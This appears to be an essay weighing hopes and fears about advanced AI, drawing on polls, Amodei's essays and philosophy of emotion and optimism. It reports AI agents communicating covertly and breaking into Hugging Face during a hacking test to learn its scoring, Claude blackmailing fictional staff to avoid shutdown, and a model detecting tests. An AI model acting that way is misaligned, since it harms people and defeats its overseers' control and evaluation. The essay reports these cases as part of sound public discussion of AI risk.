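# Should humans be worried or excited about the future of AI? How to weigh the hopes and the fears

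## What people hope for and fear from advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as translating, programming, reading medical scans or proving theorems. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of the 3,488 adults it surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% felt more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% felt more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

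The full run of answers, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), has an odd shape. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, jumped to 52% by August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the rise fell in the months after ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, and three more years of much stronger AI have hardly moved the total. The June 2025 round, for which MarketingProfs reports a sample of 5,023, looked almost the same as the latest one. Young people are the exception. Among adults under 30 the concerned share went from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and most of that climb came after 2024. (Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, so the first figure deserves less trust than the rest.)

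The wording of survey questions considerably changes how many people give negative or positive answers about AI, but hardly affects which group is larger. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive answers in each. One came from Gallup, which asked about harm and good instead of feelings. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% expected more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and just over half said the two were equal. The negative and positive shares are both larger in Quinnipiac University's results, which have no middle category.

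Opinion is milder elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* asked the same question in 25 countries, and the largest group was equally excited and concerned, according to the medians reported by New Space Economy. The polling company Ipsos asked about each feeling separately in 30 countries. Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 52% were excited about products that use AI and 53% said AI made them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which gives the survey's sample and dates, lists the nervous share as 52%.

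| Survey | When | Who answered | Negative | Equally both | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 US adults | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, in Roser | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | 55% | – | 34% |
| Pew, in New Space Economy | 2025 | adults in 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |
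| Ipsos | 21 March–4 April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | 53% | – | 52% |

The Ipsos row adds up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers. The overlap is larger in Quinnipiac's March poll, which also asked about each feeling separately. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. People can feel concern and excitement at the same time, and a question that makes them choose between the two hides this.

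### Where AI stands in late 2026

Most of these questions are about AI in general or in daily life, rather than advanced AI, which matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. By December 2026 AI had reached expert level in mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The best models also often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers.

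AI has already produced both benefits and accidents. The news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, which gives an extra day's warning. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's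 scoring worked.

### The hopes

People hope advanced AI will bring cures and longer lives, material abundance, faster science, and protection from dangers they already face. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described these hopes in unusually specific terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He assumes "powerful AI", a system at the upper end of advanced AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

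Amodei estimates how much such a country could achieve by asking what besides intelligence limits progress. Cells take time to grow, data can be scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He thinks intelligence would still matter a great deal in biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known of the bacterial mechanism since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. He argues that more talent could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

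The estimate assumes that a shortage of talent limits discovery. Amodei's evidence is that the same few people make discoveries repeatedly, often in small, poorly funded projects. Their repeated success could also be due to better laboratories and colleagues, so the factor of ten is an informed guess, which is how Amodei, a former biologist, presents it.

He bases his medical hopes on this. They include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. The lifespan claim is his weakest inference. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, and he assumes it can double again. But the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, as he concedes, while the next would require slowing aging.

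He is less sure about abundance, because economies depend on institutions and levels of corruption as well as on ideas. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per head would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, ignoring population growth. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of roughly $13,000.

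The same advances could also give people some protection from other dangers. Vaccines guard against epidemics, better crops against hunger, and cheaper clean energy against climate change. But Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours peace or democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict.

### The fears

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turns to what could go wrong. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and can take ten actions for every one of ours. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. His hopes start from the same premise, so he is describing two possible results of a single technology.

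An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. This can happen because companies train a model on vast amounts of text and then on many tasks, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot be sure what that process has produced. A well-known argument for expecting disaster holds that training teaches a model to reach many different goals, and that because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, the model learns to seek power in general and continues to do so in the world at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this treats a loose story about incentives as a proof. It assumes a model with a single coherent goal, whereas researchers at his company find that real models absorb a jumble of humanlike characters from their training text. He accepts a weaker version of the argument, in which training goes wrong in unpredictable ways, some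 of the resulting faults will be persistent and destructive, and such a fault in a very capable system could threaten everyone.

Amodei has some evidence. When researchers told Claude in a laboratory test that they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same. Critics object that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that one of Anthropic's experiments produced destructive behaviour in real training environments. That is a fair answer, but it gives little idea of how often such behaviour would appear in use. Testing before release may not settle that either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested in some of its tests.

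People can misuse an AI that works as intended. Amodei argues that those who want to kill at random have so far lacked the skill to start a plague, and that those with the skill have mostly had careers and a lot to lose. An AI that coaches anyone to expert level would give that skill to people who want to kill. Americans worry more about misuse than misalignment. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

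Another fear is that people who are already powerful will misuse AI to gain more power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and informers to follow their orders. Rulers would need fewer such people if they had fully autonomous weapons and AI that could search every conversation in a country for disloyalty. Amodei also fears that whoever leads in AI could keep pulling further ahead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He is unsure that nuclear weapons would still deter a conqueror, though some people trust them to. AI might find the submarines that carry them, or a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment for a nuclear response.

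Most people share a fear of losing work to AI. Gallup found that 79% of US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. History is somewhat reassuring, since about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and as machines replaced farm labour, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei expects AI to be different because it is arriving faster and covers most mental skills at once, including those that new jobs would require. In 2025 he predicted that it could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what he is least bad at. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, small transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with humans, and even if trade continued,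 wages could be very low. He worries less about people losing their sense of purpose, arguing in the 2024 essay that meaning comes mostly from relationships and that people already enjoy games and sports at which others far surpass them.

Amodei sells the technology he describes. Quartz wrote that his warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital", and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits. His financial interest is a reason to check each of his arguments and to give little weight to a forecast just because he made it.

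### Credence, utility and expected value

Weighing such hopes against such fears takes a few technical terms, and an early flight is enough to introduce them. A traveller can leave for the airport at six, which is sure to be early enough, or sleep until seven. Her credence that a seven o'clock start will make her miss the plane is 0.1. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, read as a probability. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, for a person or by a given standard. Say that catching the plane after an early start has utility 0, catching it after an extra hour's sleep has utility 10, and missing it has utility −200. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the later start that is

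0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11,

which is worse than the 0 of the early start. By this reckoning she should get up at six, even though nine times out of ten the extra hour would have done no harm.

One fear about advanced AI is that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one, while a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not if civilisation recovered.

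### What to expect, what to feel and what to do

Pollsters ask people what they expect from AI, how they feel about it and what should be done about it. These are separate questions, because someone can expect AI to turn out well, feel calm about it and still want precautions. When 71% of US adults told Pew Research Center that AI will mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, they were stating an expectation. People who say they are "more concerned than excited" are describing a feeling. On what should be done, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30% want companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% want them to slow down, and 86% support independent safety standards even if that slows development.

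In the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. He may be right, but the answers don't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely may still be very concerned because so much is at stake.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Voters may not care, as the headline says, but other explanations fit the results equally well. Some may be frightened but think their vote can't change anything, and some may have said "likely" without much thought. Amodei, by contrast, calls humanity's odds good, yet wants laws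 that make AI companies disclose the dangers they find.

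## Fear, worry, hope and excitement, and when each is justified

The pollsters' word "concerned" covers several states that philosophers of emotion distinguish. Someone who says "I'm afraid it will rain tomorrow" is usually unsure about the weather and feels no fear. In *Frightening Times*, Bordini and Torrengo (2020) exclude such remarks from their account of fear. They also exclude lasting tendencies, such as a fear of snakes, which a man still has while he sleeps. Their account is of episodes of fear, in which something strikes a person as dangerous and she feels an urge to act. If a growling dog comes towards her, her fear is appropriate if the dog is dangerous and mistaken if it is just being friendly.

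Probably few of the people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI were feeling worried when they answered. They were more likely reporting a tendency to worry, or just a belief that AI may do harm.

Worry (or anxiety, as the difference hardly matters here) is about threats that may not be there. In *The Anxious Mind*, Kurth (2018) describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty". A person who senses that something may be wrong feels uneasy, takes more care and looks for information. His best example is Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has performed more than 400 brain operations and still gets anxious when deciding whether to cut out more of a tumour at the risk of damaging healthy tissue. Marsh stops when the anxiety rises, and attributes this to experience.

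People can fear future dangers as well as present ones. Bordini and Torrengo describe a fugitive who knows that the police are on their way, and whose heart pounds over an arrest that hasn't happened yet. This is a good counterexample to the view that we fear only present dangers and feel apprehension about future ones. How definite a threat looks seems to separate fear from worry better than when it will arrive. An engineer who watches AI agents break into her company's servers has reason to fear, while someone who doesn't know whether next year's models will be misaligned has reason to worry, and finding out would help her most.

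### Hope and excitement

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Gordon classed hope, fear and worry as "epistemic emotions", which people can have only while they don't know the relevant facts. A student who has read her exam result can be glad or sorry about it, but she can no longer hope that she passed or worry that she failed.

On what philosophers call the standard account, a person hopes for something if she wants it and believes that it is possible but not certain. She can hope for it even if she thinks it is extremely unlikely. Hope therefore differs from optimism, which involves expecting the good outcome, and from wishing, since people can wish for things they believe are impossible, such as flying like a bird.

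The best-known objection is that two people can have the same desire and belief but differ in hope. Adrienne Martin imagines two patients with terminal cancer, Alan and Bess, who join the trial of a drug with less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both know the odds and want equally to live. The thought that she may be the one in a hundred keeps Bess going, while Alan keeps thinking of the other 99. Something besides desire and belief must explain this difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017) sets out several proposals for what it is.

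Philip Pettit's is that substantial hope means acting as if the good outcome were going to happen, or at least had a good chance, much as a cautious person acts as if the bad one were. Bess, on this view, makes plans for next year. Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually pretend that the odds are better than they are. They take the odds as they find them and judge them good enough to try. (A Bess who really acted as if a cure were likely might also put off making her will.)

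Ariel Meirav thinks the difference between hope and despair lies in how people see whatever controls the outcome, such as nature, fate or God. Bess hopes because she sees it as good, and Alan despairs because he doesn't. This fits AI fairly well, because two people who think AI-made cures equally likely may differ in how far they trust the companies and governments that will decide who gets them. It fits other cases less well, since people hope to win lotteries without thinking well of chance, and people under an unjust government may hope for better while thinking very badly of those in charge.

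Martin answers that Bess treats her slim chance as permission to plan, daydream and look forward, and her wish to live as a reason to do so. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale reply that this takes more reflection than hope needs, since people sometimes catch themselves hoping for things they think they shouldn't hope for. Andrew Chignell suggests more simply that Bess focuses on the cure being possible, while Alan focuses on it being improbable. That fits the example well, but it may only redescribe the difference between them. If any of these views is right, people could agree completely about the odds of a good future with AI and still not be equally hopeful.

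Excitement, unlike hope, doesn't need uncertainty, since a child can be excited about a birthday that is certain to come. But it seems to need the good thing to feel near or likely, and it adds a pleasant restlessness that hope doesn't require. Bess may be justified in hoping for a cure at odds of one in a hundred, but if she were excited about it, her doctors would wonder whether she had understood the odds. Similarly, a person can hope that AI will end Alzheimer's disease, think it unlikely in her lifetime, and truthfully tell a pollster that she isn't excited. Pew's 9% who feel more excited than concerned must therefore leave out many hopeful people.

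### When an emotion is fitting

An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear of a dog, for example, is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have argued since 2000 that people confuse fittingness with other grounds for approving or disapproving of emotions. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gave the example of a cutting joke at a friend's expense. Perhaps a good friend should be angry instead of amused, but that doesn't mean the joke isn't funny. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that a feeling doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that an emotion can therefore be both fitting and morally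 objectionable.

Whether a feeling is useful, like whether it is moral, has no bearing on whether it is fitting. In *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, Fritz (2022) points out that a reward for hoping would make hope worth having but no more fitting. It is easy to confuse usefulness with fit when thinking about AI. Fear of AI may let a rival country get ahead, and hope may make people careless. These are reasons to encourage or discourage a feeling, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous.

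An emotion can also be reasonable without being fitting. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes, through no fault of her own, that she has won the lottery when she hasn't. Her joy is warranted, because her evidence supports it, but it isn't fitting, because she hasn't won.

Fear makes this distinction awkward. Blatter imagines an investor whose broker calls to say that the stock market has just crashed, and then the investor's phone dies. The investor knows that the money is already either gone or safe, so there is no longer an objective chance of losing it in the crash. Yet the fear seems reasonable. If fear fits only where there is an objective chance of harm, and is warranted only when a person has reason to think it fits, the investor's fear can't be warranted. Blatter therefore gives up that definition of warrant. Something similar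 holds for a finished AI model, which either has dangerous aims or doesn't. If its engineers fear that it does, their fear has to be judged by the credence their evidence supports, because the fact is already settled.

It is harder to say how likely and how bad a harm must be before it counts as a danger. People occasionally choke on cherries, D'Arms observes, but eating cherries isn't dangerous. He doubts that anyone can set the threshold without asking what it makes sense to fear. Two parents may agree on how likely concussion is from heading a football, and on how bad it is, yet disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children. An intelligent alien without emotions would find the category of danger puzzling, because it would adjust its actions to the size of each risk. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that nobody can state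 when fear is fitting without referring to fear itself. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, two people who both put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 2% could disagree about whether AI is dangerous without either being wrong about the facts.

### A patient before an operation

A patient is about to have a heart operation. Of people in her condition, 95% survive it and recover, and the other 5% die. She wants to live, and her survival is possible but not certain, so she meets the standard account's conditions for hope. Fear is also fitting, because death is a very great harm and a 5% chance of it is well above the chance of choking on a cherry.

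Fritz's theory explains why hope and worry go together. He argues that the evidence permits fitting hope or worry about something exactly when it makes it rational to suspend judgement about it. By suspending judgement, he means having a middling degree of confidence, short of both belief and disbelief. Anyone who suspends judgement about whether the patient will survive thereby suspends judgement about whether she will die, so the evidence permits hope that she will survive if and only if it permits worry that she won't. If survival is good and death is bad, either both attitudes are fitting or neither is.

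It is unclear whether a credence of 0.95 is middling, and Fritz does not set a figure. A surgeon with that credence might say that she simply believes the patient will live. If that is the rational attitude, hope and worry are both out of place, and the patient should just look forward to going home. But it would be odd for the patient's family to accept either conclusion when there is a one in twenty chance of death. This suggests that the range for suspending judgement is wide, or that it widens when a life is at stake. Fritz allows for the second possibility.

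Seneca, the Roman Stoic, thought that hope and fear go together, like a prisoner and the escort handcuffed to him, and advised people to be rid of both. David Hume thought that people considering an uncertain event swing between joy at one outcome and grief at the other, and that they call the mixture hope when joy is the larger part and fear when grief is.

Asking whether humans should be worried or excited about AI wrongly treats the two as alternatives, like asking whether a patient should hope or fear. If the evidence leaves open both a cure for most diseases and a catastrophe, hope for the first and worry about the second can both be justified. One can still ask which feeling should be stronger, as Pew in effect does.

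### Small chances and vast stakes

The obvious rule is to make the strength of a feeling proportional to the credence multiplied by how good or bad the outcome would be. Give the patient's own death a badness of 100. Her fear should then have strength 0.05 × 100 = 5. Now take someone with a credence of 0.01 that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and count each death as equally bad. The rule gives

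0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 100 = 8,000,000,000,

which is 1.6 billion times the patient's fear. Nobody can feel that, and a person who came anywhere near it couldn't get out of bed.

So either everyone's fear falls absurdly short of what is fitting, or fitting fear doesn't have to be proportional to the danger. The second seems more plausible. If D'Arms is right that calling something dangerous means that it merits fear, the judgement sets a threshold, above which fear serves to seize attention and put other goals aside. Fear can reasonably be stronger for worse or more likely harms without increasing in proportion. Actions, however, can be proportional, because a government can spend a thousand times as much on one danger as on another. D'Arms's alien would do all its weighing through its actions, and humans can do much of theirs that way too, once fear or hope has drawn their attention.

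Part of the fear about AI is also ordinary in size. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within her lifetime puts her own risk of dying from it at 5%, the same as the patient's estimate of her own risk. The rest of her fear is concern for other people, which often moves people to act without feeling much like terror.

Views differ on how small a chance can be before worry is no longer fitting. On one view, any possibility is enough, however slim. Fritz objects with the example of a baseball fan who has confirmed with every reliable source that his team is out of the playoffs. There may still be a tiny chance that the sources are wrong, but it seems too small to support hope. Anyone who dismisses worry about a one-in-a-million catastrophe for this reason must also dismiss hope for a one-in-a-million paradise, unless they can show that the stakes or the evidence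 differ.

### Do fears outgrow hopes?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that fears of AI are so common because good outcomes often need many things to go well, while a bad one often needs only one thing to go wrong. Over the next day this makes little difference because bad outcomes are rare, and a person's hopes and fears are about equal. But the more of the world and the future she considers, the more parts she has for building worrying scenarios, and the more those parts depend on one another. She can even worry about abstract categories that she doesn't understand well enough to build a scenario from. Ancient people had gods to fear but knew of fewer things and processes to worry about. Hanson thinks AI is close to an extreme case, since it could affect everything that matters and has done little concrete harm so far. He had made the related point in *What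 Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023) that fears expand to fill gaps in knowledge.

The first step of this argument supports fears of AI, though a reader could take the argument as a reason to discount them. Suppose a good outcome needs ten independent things to go well, each with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With a hundred such things, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the future has this structure, fears should grow as the scope widens.

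The calculation leaves out repair. If people catch and fix nine failures in ten, each part fails permanently with probability 0.001, and the chance that all hundred hold is back to about 0.90. Much therefore depends on whether people could notice and correct failures of advanced AI in time, which Hanson's argument doesn't cover.

His point about the ease of inventing scenarios is stronger. Describing an AI-assisted plague in ten ways doesn't make it ten times as likely, so a worrier should divide its probability among the ten versions. But the same goes for hopes. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* uses the term "horizon bias" for the assumption that whatever people can imagine technology achieving must be within reach. Amodei's list of cures is an obvious place to check for this bias.

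Hanson concedes that investors show great hopes and that his claim is about published words. One reader commented on his post that a race costing more than a trillion dollars rests entirely on such hopes. Another cited the Hugging Face break-in as a concrete harm that had been foreseen. Pew's figures also give his claim little support. If learning more about AI gave people more to fear, one might expect concern to have kept rising after August 2023, but it has stayed almost flat. This is weak evidence, though, because the poll measures how many people are worried, not how many worries they have.

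### Liking a technology and judging it

Feelings can also shape the estimates they are supposed to be based on. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. People tended to give lower risk ratings to those they rated as more beneficial, and this pattern was linked to how favourably they viewed each one overall.

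In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested whether a general feeling of liking or disliking was producing people's ratings of both risk and benefit. In one experiment, some people had to answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between the two ratings became stronger. In another, people received information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who learned that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risk, and information about risk shifted estimates of benefit in a similar way. The "affect heuristic" is this use of a feeling as a shortcut.

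The second result could also reflect sensible reasoning, since someone who hears that a technology works very well might infer that competent people built it and made it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain this way, because time pressure gives people no new information.

The short cut is especially doubtful for AI, because one ability can produce both the benefit and the danger. In Amodei's essays, the biological skill that could cure diseases could also help someone start a plague. A person therefore has some reason to raise her estimates of both benefit and danger if she thinks AI will become very capable, and to lower both if she thinks it will stall. Someone who finds every promised benefit convincing and every risk far-fetched, or the reverse, should check whether she judged the benefits and the risks separately.

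### What hope and fear do to action

Kurth defends anxiety on the grounds that it makes people stop and think. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century opponent of slavery, felt uneasy when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. The unease persisted until he told his employer and the buyer that he thought slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. Kurth counts this as anxiety serving a moral purpose, and it did make Woolman speak up, although he still wrote the bill of sale.

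Evidence on whether anxiety improves performance is mixed. Kurth quotes the psychologist David Barlow, who cites a 1908 experiment by Yerkes and Dodson as showing that moderately anxious animals did better at a simple task than calm ones. But Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of electric shocks given to mice, which is not a direct measure of anxiety. Kurth also cites a review of research on tests and other evaluations, which found anxiety "predominantly harmful to task performance". He replies that vivid, extreme cases distort our view of anxiety, and that everyday twinges do more good. He may be right, but that doesn't support badly frightening people about AI to make them careful.

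In *Be not afraid*, Paytas (2021) goes further and defends fearlessness even where fear would be fitting. He argues that a fearless person has a more harmonious mind and acts on her values more reliably. She can still take precautions, because wanting to avoid a threat need not involve fear. The philosopher Hans Jonas, by contrast, wanted fear to guide decisions about powerful technology. Paytas's view is more attractive for someone who already knows the dangers than for someone who has yet to find them, since unease often prompts people to look for them.

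Hope has an equally mixed reputation. Thomas Aquinas held that people hope for things that are difficult but possible, and that recognizing both makes them try harder. He also noted that inexperience and drink produce hope. Vazard, in *Is Hope More Like Faith or More Like Worry?*, describes two accounts of how hope helps people act under uncertainty: like faith, by giving them the resolve to continue, or like worry, by keeping them thinking about what might happen. A researcher trying to make AI safe could benefit from both, since resolve alone might keep her working on a method that has stopped looking promising.

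Hope doesn't require good odds either. In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), written largely with climate change in mind, Mara van der Lugt argues that a dark view of the future is compatible with hope and activism, and that we should avoid fatalism. On the standard account of hope, someone who thinks a good outcome has only a 20% chance can still hope for it. If her work could raise that chance to 25%, she also has a reason to do it.

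## What it means to be an optimist or a pessimist about AI

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who worries about existential risk, has attributed the difference between technological optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which reports the remark, instead traces the dispute to different beliefs about how technology changes. Optimism, unlike hope, involves a claim about how things will go, and people can give reasons for such a claim. If the difference were only one of mood, there would be little to discuss, because people don't argue each other out of moods.

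Many people may never have weighed AI separately from other technology. *Conditional Values* (2026) found that, in most of the countries it covers, belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted a favourable view of AI better than any other attitude did. A long record of useful inventions is some evidence that the next one will be useful too, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because few earlier inventions could act by themselves.

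### When the good prevails

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher defines an optimist as someone who holds that the good prevails over the bad. A techno-optimist also holds that technology plays a key role in this. Danaher treats optimism as a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time, so a low mood wouldn't by itself make Hinton a pessimist. Optimists needn't think that things are improving, since some think life is good now and worry about losing what they have.

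Optimists differ in how far they think the good outweighs the bad, whether they mean the present or the future, how sure they are, and whose good they have in mind. A person can be optimistic about her own life, humanity or the whole universe. Danaher (2023) points out in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* that the wider claims are harder to defend. A nurse can cite her good health and secure job as evidence about her own life, but nobody has comparable evidence about the universe.

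Techno-optimists also differ in how much they credit technology. The strongest optimists are certain that the good will prevail by a wide margin, and think technology is necessary and sufficient for this. Moderates think it is more likely than not that the good will prevail by a fair margin, with technology playing an important part. The weakest optimists hold only that the good could narrowly prevail with technology's help. People can mix these positions, for example by thinking that AI has a small chance of bringing about a good future, but that such a future would be extremely good.

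Danaher thinks the least arbitrary place to draw the line for optimism is the point at which the good starts to outweigh the bad. It would be simpler to define an optimist about AI as someone who thinks it will make things better, but he asks, "Better relative to what?" If any improvement were enough, people in a miserable world would have grounds for optimism because they were about to get an extra ice cream each week. Requiring a substantial improvement doesn't help much, because any choice between ten times better and a hundred times better looks arbitrary.

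### An argument with four premises

From this definition Danaher builds a template that any argument for techno-optimism should fit. It starts from the principle that techno-optimism is correct if the good probably prevails, now or in the future, and technology probably plays a key role in that. The arguer then has to supply four premises:

- **Facts:** what the world is probably like, or will be like.
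- **Values:** the standards for deciding whether the good prevails.
- **Evaluation:** by those standards, the good probably does prevail over the bad.
- **Technology:** technology probably plays a key role in making the evaluation true.

Suppose an optimist about AI predicts that within twenty years most cancers will be curable, average incomes will have doubled and a third of workers will have lost their jobs. She values health, income and having useful work, and she judges that the gains in health and income outweigh the lost jobs. She also credits AI with those gains.

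A critic could dispute any of these steps. He might expect fewer cures, or insist on counting freedom as well. He might accept her facts and values but think losing useful work is worse than she allows. Or he might credit the gains mainly to governments that paid for the treatments and shared out the income. The template shows which of these disagreements two people are having. A pessimist can also use it to argue that the bad will prevail.

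Its weak point is the word "probably", which doesn't account for how bad the alternative could be. If the good has a 60% chance of prevailing, it probably will, whether the remaining 40% is a chance of mild disappointment or of everyone dying.

### A favourable spread of outcomes

Peter Königs (2022), in *What is Techno-Optimism?*, replied that Danaher had picked the wrong question. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never asked whether the world contains more good than bad. This is even clearer for a single technology, since a person need only expect AI to do people good on the whole to be optimistic about it. In practice, people ask the question to decide whether to encourage, regulate or stop a technology, and that depends on whether it will make things better or worse.

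The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, whom Danaher criticises in the 2023 article, calls himself a "positive pessimist" because he thinks life is mostly suffering but that technology relieves some of it. Danaher denies that this makes Sorgner a techno-optimist, but by Königs's reasoning it could.

Because people usually think that a technology could have several outcomes, Königs defines optimism and pessimism by the whole range of them, including how good and how likely each one is, rather than simply by whether someone expects improvement. An optimist believes that this range is favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo, while a pessimist believes that it is unfavourable.

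Königs gives three scenarios. In the first, a technology is certain to do good on balance, and anyone who believes this is an optimist about it. In the second, it will very probably do a lot of good and has a small chance of doing negligible harm, which is also a case for optimism. In the third, the technology has roughly an 80% chance of doing good on balance and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Königs calls this spread of outcomes unfavourable and the person who believes in it a pessimist, although she expects a good outcome. He writes that if somebody said we can be optimistic about AI because it has only a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, we would take it for a cynical joke.

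Someone can expect an option to turn out well and still have reason to reject it, like the traveller with the early flight. Danaher's template, however, could count the person in the last scenario as an optimist. If the good prevails whenever the technology works, and prevails because of the technology, then the good will probably prevail and, by that template, techno-optimism is correct. This seems to me too important a mistake to leave in a definition meant for AI.

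Königs's verdict depends on how much good the technology would do, which he doesn't specify. If an 80% chance of benefit comes with a 20% chance of extinction, and extinction has a utility of −100, then a benefit of 10 gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, and the spread of possible outcomes is unfavourable. With a benefit of 50, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20, and the same odds favour going ahead. He admits that many cases are harder than his three, and leaves open how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligence.

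### Compared with what?

If a patient would soon die without an operation, a surgeon might express optimism about its 80% chance of success, and nobody would think this was a joke. The odds are the same as in Königs's last scenario, but the alternative to the operation is much worse. A baseline is the future that someone compares with a future containing advanced AI. Königs calls it the "status quo", which is slightly misleading because the present won't simply continue if advanced AI never arrives.

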